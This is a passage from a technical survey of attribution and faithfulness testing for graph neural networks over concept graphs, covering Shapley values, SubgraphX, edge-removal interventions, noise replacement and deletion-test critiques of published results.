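The two-concept network shows how much the choice of players matters. If only the concepts are players and the relation is always present, the concepts can join in two orders, and whichever joins last raises the output from 0 to 1. If the relation is also a player, there are six orders, and each of the three players joins last in two of them.

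| Method | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Relation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley, concepts as players | 0.5 | 0.5 | always present | 1 |
| Shapley, all three as players | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The network is the same in every row, but the first concept's Shapley value falls from a half to a third when the relation is also scored. A concept's share therefore depends on what else the researcher scores. Integrated gradients gave 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31 when all three parts moved together. The Shapley values are equal because they are calculated only from cases where each part is fully present or fully absent, and in those cases the three parts are interchangeable.

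The effect can be large in a real concept graph. The graph of Ge and colleagues has four concepts and twelve relations. Suppose the class score required all sixteen. If only the concepts were players, each would get a quarter of the output. If all sixteen were players, each would get a sixteenth, so the relations together would get three quarters, only because there are more of them. Someone who added up the shares in each group might conclude that the network relies mainly on spatial structure.

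Exact Shapley values need one run of the network for every set of players. Four concepts need 16 runs, and adding their twelve relations raises this to 65,536, which is still feasible with a small GNN. Ten concepts need 1,024 runs, but adding the ninety relations of a fully connected graph raises this to $2^{100}$, which is infeasible, so researchers have to sample. Muschalik and colleagues found a way to reduce the number of runs for sparse graphs. For a molecule with 30 atoms, they need 7,693 runs instead of about a billion, because atoms too far apart to influence the same node have no joint effect when the readout is linear. In a fully connected concept graph, no two concepts are far apart, so this method saves no runs.

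### SubgraphX

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, score connected groups of nodes instead of single ones. Their method, SubgraphX, treats a candidate group as one player and every node outside it as a separate player. It searches for the best group as follows:

1. The search starts from the whole graph, which is the root of a tree.
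2. Each branch removes one node together with its edges. If the graph falls apart, only the largest piece remains.
3. At each step, the program follows the branch with the highest total of two numbers: the average score that it has found along that branch so far, and a bonus for promising branches that it has rarely visited.
4. When the group is small enough, the program records its score and updates the averages along the path.
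5. After a fixed number of passes, 20 in the experiments, it returns the small group with the highest score.

To save time, SubgraphX estimates each Shapley value from 100 random sets of players and considers only nodes close enough to exchange messages with the group. On molecules with about 25 atoms, explanations took an average of 78 seconds, compared with 865 seconds when the program sampled from the whole graph. But Yuan and colleagues used 1,000 samples in the slower version, which probably explains most of the difference.

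A graph of four concepts has only 15 groups, and in a fully connected graph they are all connected, so a program can score them all without a search. Two other features of SubgraphX matter more for concept graphs. A group always includes all the edges between its members, so a high score for "ladder and wheel" does not show whether their relation matters. The scores of groups also can't be added together, because each group is scored with a different set of players. If the class requires three concepts, each scores 1/3 on its own, but two of them scored as a group get 1/2 rather than the sum, 2/3.

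### Joint effects

The Shapley value takes combinations into account but summarizes them in one number per part. The table compares a class that requires both of two concepts with a class for which either one is enough.

| | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one concept | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Joint effect | +1 | −1 |

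The Shapley values are identical, although the two networks follow different rules. The last row separates them. It contains the Möbius interaction, which is the part of the output that belongs to a set of players as a whole and to none of its smaller subsets. For two concepts it is

$$m(\{1,2\}) = \nu(\{1,2\}) - \nu(\{1\}) - \nu(\{2\}) + \nu(\varnothing).$$

A positive value means the concepts contribute more together than separately, and a negative value means they partly duplicate each other. In the two-concept network with the relation as a player, the only nonzero joint effect is that of all three parts, which is 1. The Shapley value gives each part a third of this 1. The joint effect describes the network better, because no part produces any output alone.

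Muschalik and colleagues computed such effects for networks that classify molecules. In a benzene molecule, the six carbon atoms in the ring had the largest positive joint effect. In a molecule that can cause mutations, the combinations of atoms in the nitro groups contributed most, more than the nitrogen atoms by themselves. Both results match what chemists know about these classes.

The joint effect of two concepts does not measure the contribution of the relation between them. When Muschalik and colleagues replaced a linear readout with a nonlinear one, they found joint effects between atoms that were too far apart to exchange messages, so the readout must have combined them. In a concept graph, a ladder and a wheel could likewise have a strong joint effect even if the edge between them contributed nothing, and only removing that edge would show whether it contributed.

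Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, argue that scoring one edge at a time misses structures such as the nitro group, whose bonds have a particular meaning only in combination. Their method, SeeExplainer, divides the graph into pieces around its best-connected nodes, then removes each piece as a whole and each edge between pieces separately. The explanation consists of every piece or edge whose removal lowers the prediction by more than removing a single edge does on average.

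Chen and colleagues illustrate synergy with a nitro group that contributes more than the sum of its two bonds. When contribution is measured by removal, a group score above the sum instead means that one bond can substitute for the other, as in the right-hand column of the table above. If the prediction requires both bonds, removing either one has the full effect of 1, so their separate scores sum to 2, while removing the whole group also has an effect of 1.

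The threshold is also a weak test of synergy, because it compares a whole piece with an average edge. If three edges each contribute 1 independently, removing all three has an effect of 3, which is above the average of 1 even without synergy. In a fully connected concept graph, no concept has more edges than another, so the division into pieces would be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues report better results than six other explainers on ten datasets, but they did not compare SeeExplainer with SubgraphX.

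### Two ways to remove a relation

All these methods use the output of a network with something removed, but there are different ways to remove it. Suppose a node averages two messages with values 1 and 3. Structural deletion removes the first message's edge, so the average becomes 3. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets the message to zero, so the average becomes 1.5.

| | Messages | Average | Contribution of the first message |
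|---|---|---|---|
| Intact graph | 1 and 3 | 2 | |
| Structural deletion | 3 | 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Message suppression | 0 and 3 | 1.5 | 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 |

The message of 1 counts against the output under structural deletion but in favour of it under suppression. Deletion leaves the node with a single neighbour, so removing the message raises the average from 2 to 3. Under suppression the node still divides by two, so removing the message lowers the average by 0.5, half the message's value. Shapley values do not resolve the conflict. If the average of no messages is zero, the two messages have Shapley values of 0 and 2 under deletion but 0.5 and 1.5 under suppression, and both pairs add up to 2.

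Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, prove that the two interventions always give the same output if a network meets three conditions:

- Adding messages of zero never changes the result of the aggregation. A sum has this property, but a mean does not, because the zeros count in its divisor.
- Removing an edge leaves the coefficients of the remaining edges unchanged. Attention violates this condition, and so does any coefficient that depends on the number of neighbours.
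- The readout uses only the final node vectors.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A mean whose coefficients equal the number of incoming edges, for example, behaves like a sum. For networks that add up their messages, Di Mauro and colleagues also give the exact difference between the two interventions in the first layer:

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}\big[c_{uv}(E\setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi_{uv}$$

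Here $E$ is the set of all edges, $U$ is the set of edges to remove, and $c_{uv}$ and $\psi_{uv}$ are the coefficient and the message from node $u$ to node $v$. The sum covers only the remaining edges, so any difference between structural deletion and suppression in that layer comes entirely from relations that the program did not remove.

### The experiments of Di Mauro and colleagues

Di Mauro and colleagues tested three common designs. GIN (graph isomorphism network) adds up messages with a coefficient of 1, so it meets the conditions and can serve as a control. GCN (graph convolutional network) uses coefficients that depend on the number of neighbours, and GATv2 uses attention. On a small graph with untrained networks, the largest difference in output between the two interventions was 0 for GIN, 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2. It was 0.410 for a fourth network, which averages its messages.

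For the main experiment, the researchers trained networks with two to five layers on nine datasets, using ten random seeds for each depth. Four datasets were synthetic, four contained molecules and one came from Reddit. They then scored the edges with integrated gradients in two ways, which gave two rankings for each graph. In one version, the gate on an edge acts before the network computes its coefficients, so closing the gate corresponds to structural deletion. In the other, the gate multiplies the finished message. For each ranking under each intervention, they removed the top-ranked edges in steps of 10%, up to half of all edges, and measured the total fall in the class score along the way.

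In all nine GIN controls, the two interventions gave the same results to within 0.00001, as the proof predicts. This makes it unlikely that coding errors caused the differences in the other networks. Di Mauro and colleagues excluded the networks for one molecular dataset because they had learned almost nothing, which left eight pairings of a dataset with GCN and three with GATv2.

| Explainer and measure | Intervention changes the comparison | Each ranking does better under its own intervention |
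|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, class score | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Integrated gradients, margin over the other classes | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Integrated gradients, class probability | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Integrated gradients, class score, both directions of an edge as one unit | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| GNNExplainer, class score | no test | 4 of 11 |

The middle column counts the combinations in which the structural ranking had a clearly greater advantage under structural deletion than under suppression. In nine combinations, each ranking also caused the larger fall under its own intervention. This is roughly as expected, since each ranking measures how the output responds to one kind of removal. But on a synthetic task about the distance between two patterns, the message ranking did better under both interventions. On another synthetic dataset, there was no clear effect, and its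 direction changed with the depth of the network.

The results for GNNExplainer were weaker, with each mask doing better under its own intervention in only four combinations. When Di Mauro and colleagues kept a single GNNExplainer ranking and changed only the intervention, the class score fell by clearly different amounts in seven of the 11 combinations. It fell more under suppression in five of these and more under deletion in two.

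Restarting GNNExplainer on the same graph often produced only weakly correlated rankings, and they had not settled even after 1,600 rounds of optimisation. The weaker result may therefore reflect unstable masks more than the two interventions. Di Mauro and colleagues call this part exploratory. Masks that disagree in this way can still score high on the stability measure of Nerini and colleagues.

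Di Mauro and colleagues do not claim that either intervention is the right one, or that a larger fall in the class score means a better explanation. Structural deletion can create molecules that could not exist, and suppression can put the network into internal states that never occurred in training. All three GATv2 combinations involve molecules, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of attention from the effect of the data. After discarding an earlier run, they chose the class score as their main measure and added datasets, and they acknowledge that the study is not a clean preregistration.

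None of the nine datasets contains concept graphs, but the proof covers any network that meets its conditions. The two-message example also shows that a single averaging node is enough to reverse a score's sign. A relation score obtained by removal is therefore incomplete without a description of how the relation was removed, just as an integrated gradients score is incomplete without its baseline.

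### Removing a concept from a fully connected graph

Deleting a bond in a large molecule directly changes the coefficients around a few atoms. In a fully connected concept graph with attention, each concept sends messages to all the others, so deleting one reweights the messages at every remaining node. Suppose a node receives a message of 2 from the ladder and a message of 1 from each of the wheel and the grill.

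| What happens to the ladder | Weights of ladder, wheel and grill | Value received | Ladder's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.5 | |
| The program deletes its node | none, 0.6, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| The program sets its vector to zero | 0.2, 0.48, 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The program suppresses its message | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The zero-vector row assumes that the vector produces a zero message and that its attention weight falls to 0.2. The ladder seems least important when the program deletes its node, because its attention weight then goes to the wheel and the grill.

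These numbers follow from a simple rule. If a concept's message $m$ has weight $c$, and $B$ is the weighted average of the other messages, suppression gives the concept a contribution of $c\,m$ at this node, while deletion gives it $c\,(m - B)$. Deletion therefore compares the concept with the other concepts, rather than with a zero message as suppression does. If all the concepts send equally strong evidence for "fire engine", deletion gives each of them a contribution of zero at that node. Averaging the final node vectors in the readout, as Hossain and colleagues do, has the same effect, because deleting a node also reduces the divisor.

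VRX has no attention. Going by its update rule, it adds up messages with fixed coefficients, so it meets the first two of the three conditions. But its readout also uses the edge vectors, which violates the third. Suppressing a message leaves the edge's vector in the readout, whereas deleting the edge removes the vector and requires a replacement value. Deleting a whole concept requires even more replacement values.

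The removal method also determines how much a concept's score includes. Deleting one of four concepts also removes six of the twelve relations, so scoring the relations separately then counts those six twice. Setting the concept's vector to zero keeps all twelve, and in VRX the network would still get some information about the ladder from their position data.

Yuan and colleagues set the features of absent nodes to zero and leave the graph intact, because they consider graphs very sensitive to structural changes. Muschalik and colleagues also avoid cutting out pieces of the graph because, they argue, GNNs adapt to particular structures and perform poorly on isolated fragments. This argument is strong for molecules, since cutting a ring in half doesn't leave a molecule, but weaker for concept graphs, since a fully connected graph stays fully connected when a concept is removed. However, VRX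 and the system of Hossain and colleagues always receive graphs of the same size, so the safest substitute for a removed concept is the value they already use for an undetected one.

Muschalik and colleagues replace an absent node's features with the average over all nodes in the graph. In a concept graph with nodes for ladder, wheel, grill and bumper, removing the ladder would replace its features with the average of all four. That average doesn't represent any concept, and a quarter of it still comes from the ladder.

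### Replacing the patch or adding noise

A program can also remove a concept from the image by covering or replacing its patch before building the graph. This is especially useful for a surrogate, because the original classifier can process the same altered image, as in VRX's repair experiment. However, the system has to detect the concepts again, and it might identify another patch, at a different position, as the ladder. The score would then combine the effect of losing the ladder with a detection error. The replacement itself can also affect the score. For example, a grey rectangle on the roof of a fire engine could shift the prediction towards "van" if the classifier has learned that vans have plain roofs.

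In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose replacing messages with noise instead of setting them to zero. They argue that zeroing removes information but also reduces the total size of the messages, and that this loss accumulates from layer to layer. The prediction may then change because the remaining signal is unusually weak. The problem could be worse in small graphs. In a fully connected graph of four concepts, each concept sends three of the twelve messages, so suppressing one concept's messages removes a quarter of the total if all messages are the same size.

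Luo and colleagues therefore mix each message $\mathbf{m}$ with a random vector $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ of the same length:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{m}} = \sqrt{\rho}\;\mathbf{m} + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

The message is intact at $\rho = 1$ and entirely replaced by noise at $\rho = 0$. Because the random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, the message's expected squared length is the same for every $\rho$.

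The random vectors used as noise average to zero, so in a linear network the average output under noise equals the output under suppression. The two differ only where the network is nonlinear. In the two-concept network, replacing the message of 1 with +1 or −1 at random gives an output of 1 or 0, so the relation's contribution averages 0.5, compared with 1 under suppression. Noise also makes the score random, so a program has to average it over many runs.

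Luo and colleagues compared noise with zeroing by keeping the messages on some edges of a molecule and removing all the others. The edges they kept were either those in the known correct explanation or the same number of random edges. They then measured how much the network's support for its original prediction fell.

| Dataset | Edges that keep their messages | Loss with zeroing | Loss with noise |
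|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count | Correct explanation | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Rings-Count | Random | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max | Correct explanation | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Rings-Max | Random | 0.48 | 0.13 |

Luo and colleagues take the smaller losses as evidence that noise keeps the network closer to its normal state, but the results for random edges suggest another explanation. If noise destroyed the information in a message, the network should do much worse when it keeps random edges than when it keeps the correct ones. On Rings-Max the losses are nearly the same, 0.13 and 0.14. The network may be getting its answer from something that the noise leaves intact, such as the nodes' own features or the size of the messages, which is part of the evidence in a network that adds evidence up. Luo and colleagues' complete method, which learns which messages to restore, agreed with the known explanations better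 on average than the other explainers they tested, so noise can be useful in a search. To serve as a way of removing a concept, noise would first have to change the prediction when it replaces only the messages that the network needs.

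## Testing whether the scores are faithful

Removing a concept and rerunning the network gives that concept a score, and it can also test scores from another method. If integrated gradients ranks the ladder first and the bumper last, deleting the ladder should lower the output for "fire engine" more than deleting the bumper. Nobody has to judge whether the ranking looks sensible, so the test meets Jacovi and Goldberg's condition that people's opinions should play no part. But the result depends on several choices, and a careless choice can make an arbitrary ranking look faithful.

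### The steps of a test

A thorough test has six steps:

1. The researcher chooses an output, such as the class score or the class probability, and keeps to one class throughout.
2. The researcher decides what replaces a removed concept and, for relations, chooses between structural deletion and message suppression.
3. A program deletes the top-scored parts and records how far the output falls. It then keeps only those parts and records how much of the output survives.
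4. The program repeats this with control rankings. At least one should use obvious information, such as how strongly each concept is present.
5. It recomputes the scores with other random seeds.
6. It replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and recomputes the scores, which should now be different.

The choice of output in the first step can change the result considerably. Suppose a two-class network uses a sigmoid to turn its evidence for "fire engine" into a probability, and the ladder and the wheel each supply 3 of the 6 units of evidence. Deleting the ladder lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.953, and then deleting the wheel lowers it to 0.5. The second drop is ten times as large, although both deletions remove the same amount of evidence. For a similar reason, the program should keep recording the output for "fire engine" even if the prediction changes to "ambulance"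 halfway through.

### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

If $f(G)$ is the output for the whole graph and $S$ is the set of top-scored parts, the two measurements in the third step are

$$D(S) = f(G) - f(G\setminus S), \qquad L(S) = f(G) - f(S).$$

$D$ is deletion fidelity, and a large value means the output depends on $S$. $L$ is the loss when only $S$ remains, and a value near zero means $S$ is sufficient. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, calls $D$ comprehensiveness and $L$ sufficiency. It averages them over several sizes of $S$, because most explainers return graded scores rather than a fixed set. Many other papers write Fidelity+ for $D$ and Fidelity− for $L$, but *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) treats "fidelity+" as another name for sufficiency, so the formula identifies the measure more reliably than the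 name does.

The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same concept. Suppose the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the strengths of the concepts ladder and grill, and both equal 1. In the network $y = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, either concept alone is enough for the full output, while $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ needs both. Both networks also have an input for wheel, which has no effect on the output.

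| Top-scored part | Either is enough: $D$ | Either is enough: $L$ | Both needed: $D$ | Both needed: $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ladder and grill | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first network, the ladder is sufficient but not necessary. Its deletion fidelity is zero, the same as the wheel's, so deletion alone can't distinguish a redundant concept from an irrelevant one. In the second network, the ladder is necessary but not sufficient, and $L$ is the same for the ladder and the wheel.

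Sometimes only one of the two measures makes sense. *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark built on models of power grids, explains a grid's class by the lines that tripped during a cascade of failures. Those lines alone do not form a power grid, so the benchmark uses deletion fidelity but not sufficiency. Relations in a concept graph have the same problem. The relation between a ladder and a wheel may be necessary for "fire engine", but a graph that kept the relation and dropped both concepts would not describe any picture.

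*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem is general. Explanations that do well on one faithfulness metric can do badly on another, and a metric can systematically miss important properties of an explanation. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) had already reported limitations in both the metrics and the networks tested.

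Azzolin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly faithful explanation of an ordinary GNN is completely uninformative if the GNN is injective, which means that it never maps two different inputs to the same result. This is presumably because any change outside the explanation alters the result at least slightly, so only the whole graph can preserve it exactly. A useful test has to tolerate small changes, and the researcher has to report the tolerance and the size of the explanation along with the result. The proof does not cover networks with a separate module that selects the explanation. In *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that explanations from these networks can be unrelated to how the networks infer labels.

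### A deletion test on concept nodes

Hossain and colleagues tested the concept scores of their own classifier, the Graph-based Concept Bottleneck Model (G-CBM). The system cuts each image into patches of 70 by 70 pixels that overlap by half, and a frozen image network turns each patch into a feature vector. Non-negative matrix factorisation then extracts the concepts by approximating these vectors as sums of a few recurring patterns, with no negative weights. A formula that favours patterns concentrated in one class sets the number of concepts, which is between 6 and 16.

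For a new image, the system calculates how strongly each patch $j$ expresses each concept $v$ and sets every strength below a threshold $\tau$ to zero. With $\tilde{s}_{jv}$ for the strengths that remain, $g(X_j)$ for the features of patch $j$ and $n$ for the number of patches, the concept's initial vector is

$$\mathbf{h}_v^{(0)} = \mathrm{GELU}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g(X_j)\,\tilde{s}_{jv}\Big),$$

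where GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. A concept that no patch expresses strongly enough is inactive, and its vector is zero. The formula also builds in redundancy. Each patch passes on its full feature vector, so a patch that expresses two concepts puts the same features into both nodes.

The graph is fully connected and its edges don't encode positions, so attention coefficients are the only representation of relations. The attention network computes these coefficients with four or six parallel sets of weights. Hossain and colleagues train this network and the final linear layer on the correct labels and leave everything else fixed. With features from ResNet-50, a common image network, G-CBM reached an AUC of 0.960 on PH2, compared with 0.903 for ResNet-50 alone. With features from MobileNet-V2, it did worse than MobileNet-V2 alone on all four datasets.

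To test the scores, a program ranks each image's concept nodes by gradient magnitude. In the deletion test, it sets the top 10% of the nodes to zero, then the top 20%, and so on until all are zero. Plotting the output at each step, presumably the probability of the predicted class, gives a curve, and a smaller area under it means the output fell sooner. The insertion test starts with every node at zero and restores them in the same order, so a larger area is better. The control ranks the nodes randomly. The test images show melanomas and harmless moles from PH2, HAM10000 and Derm7pt, and ambulances and recreational vehicles from ImageNet.

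| Dataset | Deletion, gradient order | Deletion, random order | Insertion, gradient order | Insertion, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 0.767 | 0.872 | 0.922 | 0.871 |
| PH2 | 0.742 | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.868 |
| Derm7pt | 0.611 | 0.770 | 0.861 | 0.766 |
| ImageNet | 0.706 | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.863 |

The gradient order does better than the random order in all eight comparisons, and Hossain and colleagues conclude that their ranking faithfully reflects the model's predictions.

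The two random columns in the table also give a rough idea of the noise. They should agree on average, because deleting a random set of concepts leaves a random set behind, and random insertion also produces a random set. On PH2 they differ by 0.031, which is plausible for a test set of about 30 images and much smaller than the 0.157 gap between the gradient and random orders in the deletion test.

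### Random order and inactive concepts

The gap may have a simpler cause than faithful scores. Hossain and colleagues do not state the threshold for the deletion test, but they write elsewhere that they retrained and tested every model at the threshold chosen for its dataset, which is 0.5 for PH2 and ResNet-50. At that threshold, an average PH2 image has only 2 active concepts out of 10. The other eight already have zero vectors, so setting them to zero changes nothing. Most deletions in a random order therefore have no effect.

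We can roughly estimate how large this advantage could be. Suppose the confidence starts at 1, falls by the same amount each time an active concept is deleted, and ends at 0.5. Then a ranking that puts the $K$ active concepts, in any order, before the inactive ones beats a random ranking of all $r$ concepts by an area of about $0.25\,(1 - K/r)$.

| Dataset | Active concepts | Gap from knowing which are active | Reported deletion gap |
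|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 3.8 of 9 | 0.14 | 0.105 |
| PH2 | 2.0 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.157 |
| Derm7pt | 9.0 of 12 | 0.06 | 0.159 |
| ImageNet | 6.4 of 8 | 0.05 | 0.149 |

On PH2 and HAM10000, knowing which concepts are active could account for the whole gap. G-CBM determines this before it computes any gradient, so on these two datasets the test may show only that active concepts tend to have larger gradients than inactive ones. That would still be a finding, because a concept with a zero vector can have a large gradient, but it is a much weaker claim than that the active concepts are ranked correctly.

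On Derm7pt and ImageNet, most concepts are active and the gap is just as large, so the gradients there probably do carry information beyond whether a concept is present. The calculation assumes equal steps, which the real curves may not have. The results also vary a great deal from image to image, with a standard deviation of 0.238 for the gradient order's deletion area on ImageNet.

A fairer control would shuffle only the active concepts. A control that is harder to beat would rank concepts by the total strength of their patches, which requires no gradients. If that ranking did as well as the gradient ranking, the gradient scores would add no information beyond how much of each concept the image contains. G-CBM has at most 12 concepts in these tests, so a program could also run the model on every possible set of concepts (at most 4,096), find the best deletion order for each image, and measure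 how close the gradient order comes to it.

Hossain and colleagues tested only nodes. They didn't delete edges or suppress messages, so the experiment provides no evidence about the attention coefficients that represent relations. When they replaced the attention network with a simpler classifier, the AUC on PH2 fell from 0.960 to 0.887 with a linear classifier and to 0.897 with a small neural network. Attention therefore helps the system classify images, but we still don't know which relations it depends on.

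### Graphs unlike the training data

Removal can also produce a graph unlike any in the network's training data. The output may then fall because the input is unusual rather than because the removed part carried evidence. This is less of a problem for G-CBM than for most systems, since zero vectors are a normal part of its training. A PH2 graph usually has eight of them, so one more makes little difference. On Derm7pt, however, graphs with only two or three active concepts must be rare, so deletion produces stranger graphs there, even though Derm7pt offers the fairer comparison.

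In a particle physics experiment, the effect of unfamiliar graphs is hard to separate from the effect of missing information. Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues (2025), in *NuGraph2 with Explainability*, applied GNNExplainer to a network that classifies energy deposits in a neutrino detector by the type of particle that left them. For one misclassified event, deleting the explanation changed the output by 0.962 on a scale from 0 to 1, and keeping only the explanation changed it by 0.960. Importance scores were also nearly uniform across edges, and Voetberg and colleagues concluded that the method was unusable on their data.

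They blame redundant edges, citing a pruning experiment. Limiting each node to 20 edges did not significantly change the network's performance, and a limit of 12, which removed about 13% of the edges in most graphs, reduced it only slightly. But redundancy alone should produce a low deletion fidelity, as it does for the ladder in the first network above, because other edges could replace the deleted ones. Two high values fit better with a network that needs most of its edges, or one that fails on any heavily altered graph.

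The mask could also explain why the two measurements agree. If it gives every edge a value near one half, the masked graph and its complement are almost identical. Both measurements would then show the effect of roughly halving the strength of every message, which is a much larger change than careful pruning. The fidelity values come from a single event, and the network labels nodes rather than whole graphs, so the result is more a reason to interpret the two numbers cautiously than evidence about how well GNNExplainer works.

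Several researchers have changed the test so that the network is not scored on unfamiliar graphs. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) removes the edges that an explainer ranks highest, then trains the network further on the reduced graphs. If the network still performs badly after this training, the removed edges must have contained information that the rest of the graph lacks. A second score measures whether the explainer ranked the edges correctly.

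Retraining deals with unfamiliarity, but the test then measures the retrained network instead of the original. Suppose the original network recognises fire engines by the ladder alone, and every fire engine also has a grill. Once the ladder is removed, the network can learn to use the grill during further training, and its performance recovers completely. The test would rate the ladder as uninformative, although the original decision depended on nothing else. Further training can also leak the answer. If an explainer removes the ladder from fire engines and the stretcher from ambulances, the network can learn to identify the class from which node is missing. F-Fidelity, a more recent method, avoids this leak by removing parts at random during the extra training, so that the missing parts are unrelated to the class. It still tests an altered network, though one that no explainer has influenced.

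Ge and colleagues masked one concept at a time when they trained their surrogate, so deleting one concept from its graph is a fair test, but deleting three is not.

Another approach keeps the network unchanged and samples subgraphs at random instead of deleting everything at once. Proszewska and Siddharth use this approach, following an analysis by Zheng and colleagues, whose method is known as Robust Fidelity. To test sufficiency, they draw subgraphs that contain the explanation and count how often the predicted class stays the same. To test necessity, they draw subgraphs that lack the explanation and count how often the class changes. Of the 16 earlier studies in their overview that measured sufficiency, only two accounted for how removal shifts graphs away from the training data.

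Random sampling can also detect redundant parts. In the network where a ladder or a grill is enough, the output is zero in two of the four possible graphs without the ladder and in one of the four without the wheel. If all graphs are equally likely, the ladder gets a necessity of 0.5 and the irrelevant wheel gets 0.25, whereas simple deletion gave both zero. Since even an irrelevant concept gets a positive score, these scores mean little without a control. They also depend on how often the program removes the other concepts, and they average over many incomplete graphs rather than measure the effect of removing the ladder from the original graph.

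Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, move furthest from the original question. They train a new GNN and penalise it for responding to nodes that the explanation marks as irrelevant. They then test it on graphs that differ from the training data, for example heavier molecules, and compare it with a GNN trained without the penalty:

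$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{P_{\text{guided}} - P_{\text{base}}}{P_{\text{base}}} \times 100\%$$

$P$ is the performance on the shifted data. The reasoning is that features that cause the class should still predict it when other things change. The experiments used 11,200 trained models, eight explainers and four types of GNN.

This score cannot test faithfulness, because it rewards explanations that identify what matters for the task, whether or not the explained network used it. Suppose a classifier recognises ambulances by the road behind them. A faithful explanation would mark the road, but it would get a low score because a new GNN restricted to the road would fail on ambulances parked elsewhere. An unfaithful explanation that marked the stretcher could get a high score. The score is reasonable for Zhang and colleagues' purpose, which is to find the true causes of a chemical property.

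### Other seeds and random weights

Proszewska and Siddharth also measured consistency, the overlap between the nodes that two runs of an explainer select for the same graph. Consistency was low for every network they tested that compares a graph with learned patterns, especially on real data. When two runs on the same network disagree, at least one of them must explain the network poorly.

Retraining the network is a different test, because two networks can solve the same task in different ways, so their explanations can differ and both be right. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" presumably means that every feature gets a place, since a ranking has no sum. If ladders and grills always appear together, one trained network may rely on the ladder and the next on the grill.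 A single ranking for both networks would be wrong about at least one of them. Hossain and colleagues trained G-CBM with three seeds and report how much its accuracy varied, but not whether the three networks ranked the concepts alike.

The last step replaces the trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the scores. If the scores stay the same, they cannot depend on what the network learned, and may reflect only the strength of each concept in the image or the structure of the graph. Hossain and colleagues mention work by Adebayo and colleagues in which several heatmap methods failed basic sanity checks, but report no such check for their own scores.

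Even with a reasonable method, the scores from a trained network and a random one will agree to some extent. For example, a linear network might have two input concepts, one four times as strong as the other, each scored by gradient times input. If the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, the stronger concept gets the larger absolute score in 84% of such networks. A high score for the strong concept in the trained network is therefore weak evidence that training affected the score. The comparison needs many random networks, and the trained network's ranking has to stand out from theirs.

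With a surrogate, a researcher can randomise either of two networks. Randomising the surrogate's weights tests the attribution method. To test the whole procedure, a researcher would randomise Xception, repeat the concept search and train a new surrogate on the randomised network's outputs. If the ladder still ranked first, its score would have to come from the procedure or the picture, since the randomised Xception would have learned nothing about fire engines. Ge and colleagues report neither check. Passing both would not establish that the scores are faithful, because a formula that combined the weights arbitrarily would also give different scores for a random network.

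### Comparing explainers without known answers

Nerini and colleagues compared eight explainers in about two million explanations, without using any known correct explanation. Their measure of faithfulness, which they call pertinence, comes from two deletion curves, one for the explainer's order and one for a random order. It is the share of steps at which the explainer's order leaves the lower output. Features and edges get separate values. These are the averages for networks that classify nodes:

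| Explainer | Features | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Gradient alone | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 |

A random ranking should score about 0.5, but it can score less because a step where both curves have the same height counts as a failure. Such ties would be common in a system like G-CBM, where deleting an inactive concept changes nothing.

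No explainer was best on every measure and task. Nerini and colleagues recommend gradient times input for most purposes, since integrated gradients was hardly more faithful and took about a hundred times as long. GNNExplainer did well on features but not on edges, so for concept graphs, a method that passes a test on concepts still needs a separate test on relations. G-CBM bases its scores on the gradient alone, which did much worse on features than gradient times input.

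The recommendation may not carry over to concept graphs, because the benchmark used two-layer networks, none of which labelled whole graphs. The sign changes that He, Rafiey and colleagues found in networks that label whole graphs would make an edge's slope at full strength a worse guide to the effect of deleting it. Nerini and colleagues also tested edges only by structural deletion. They left out SubgraphX and PGExplainer, among others, because these did not meet their requirements for licences, tasks and types of output.

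### A limit on complete scores

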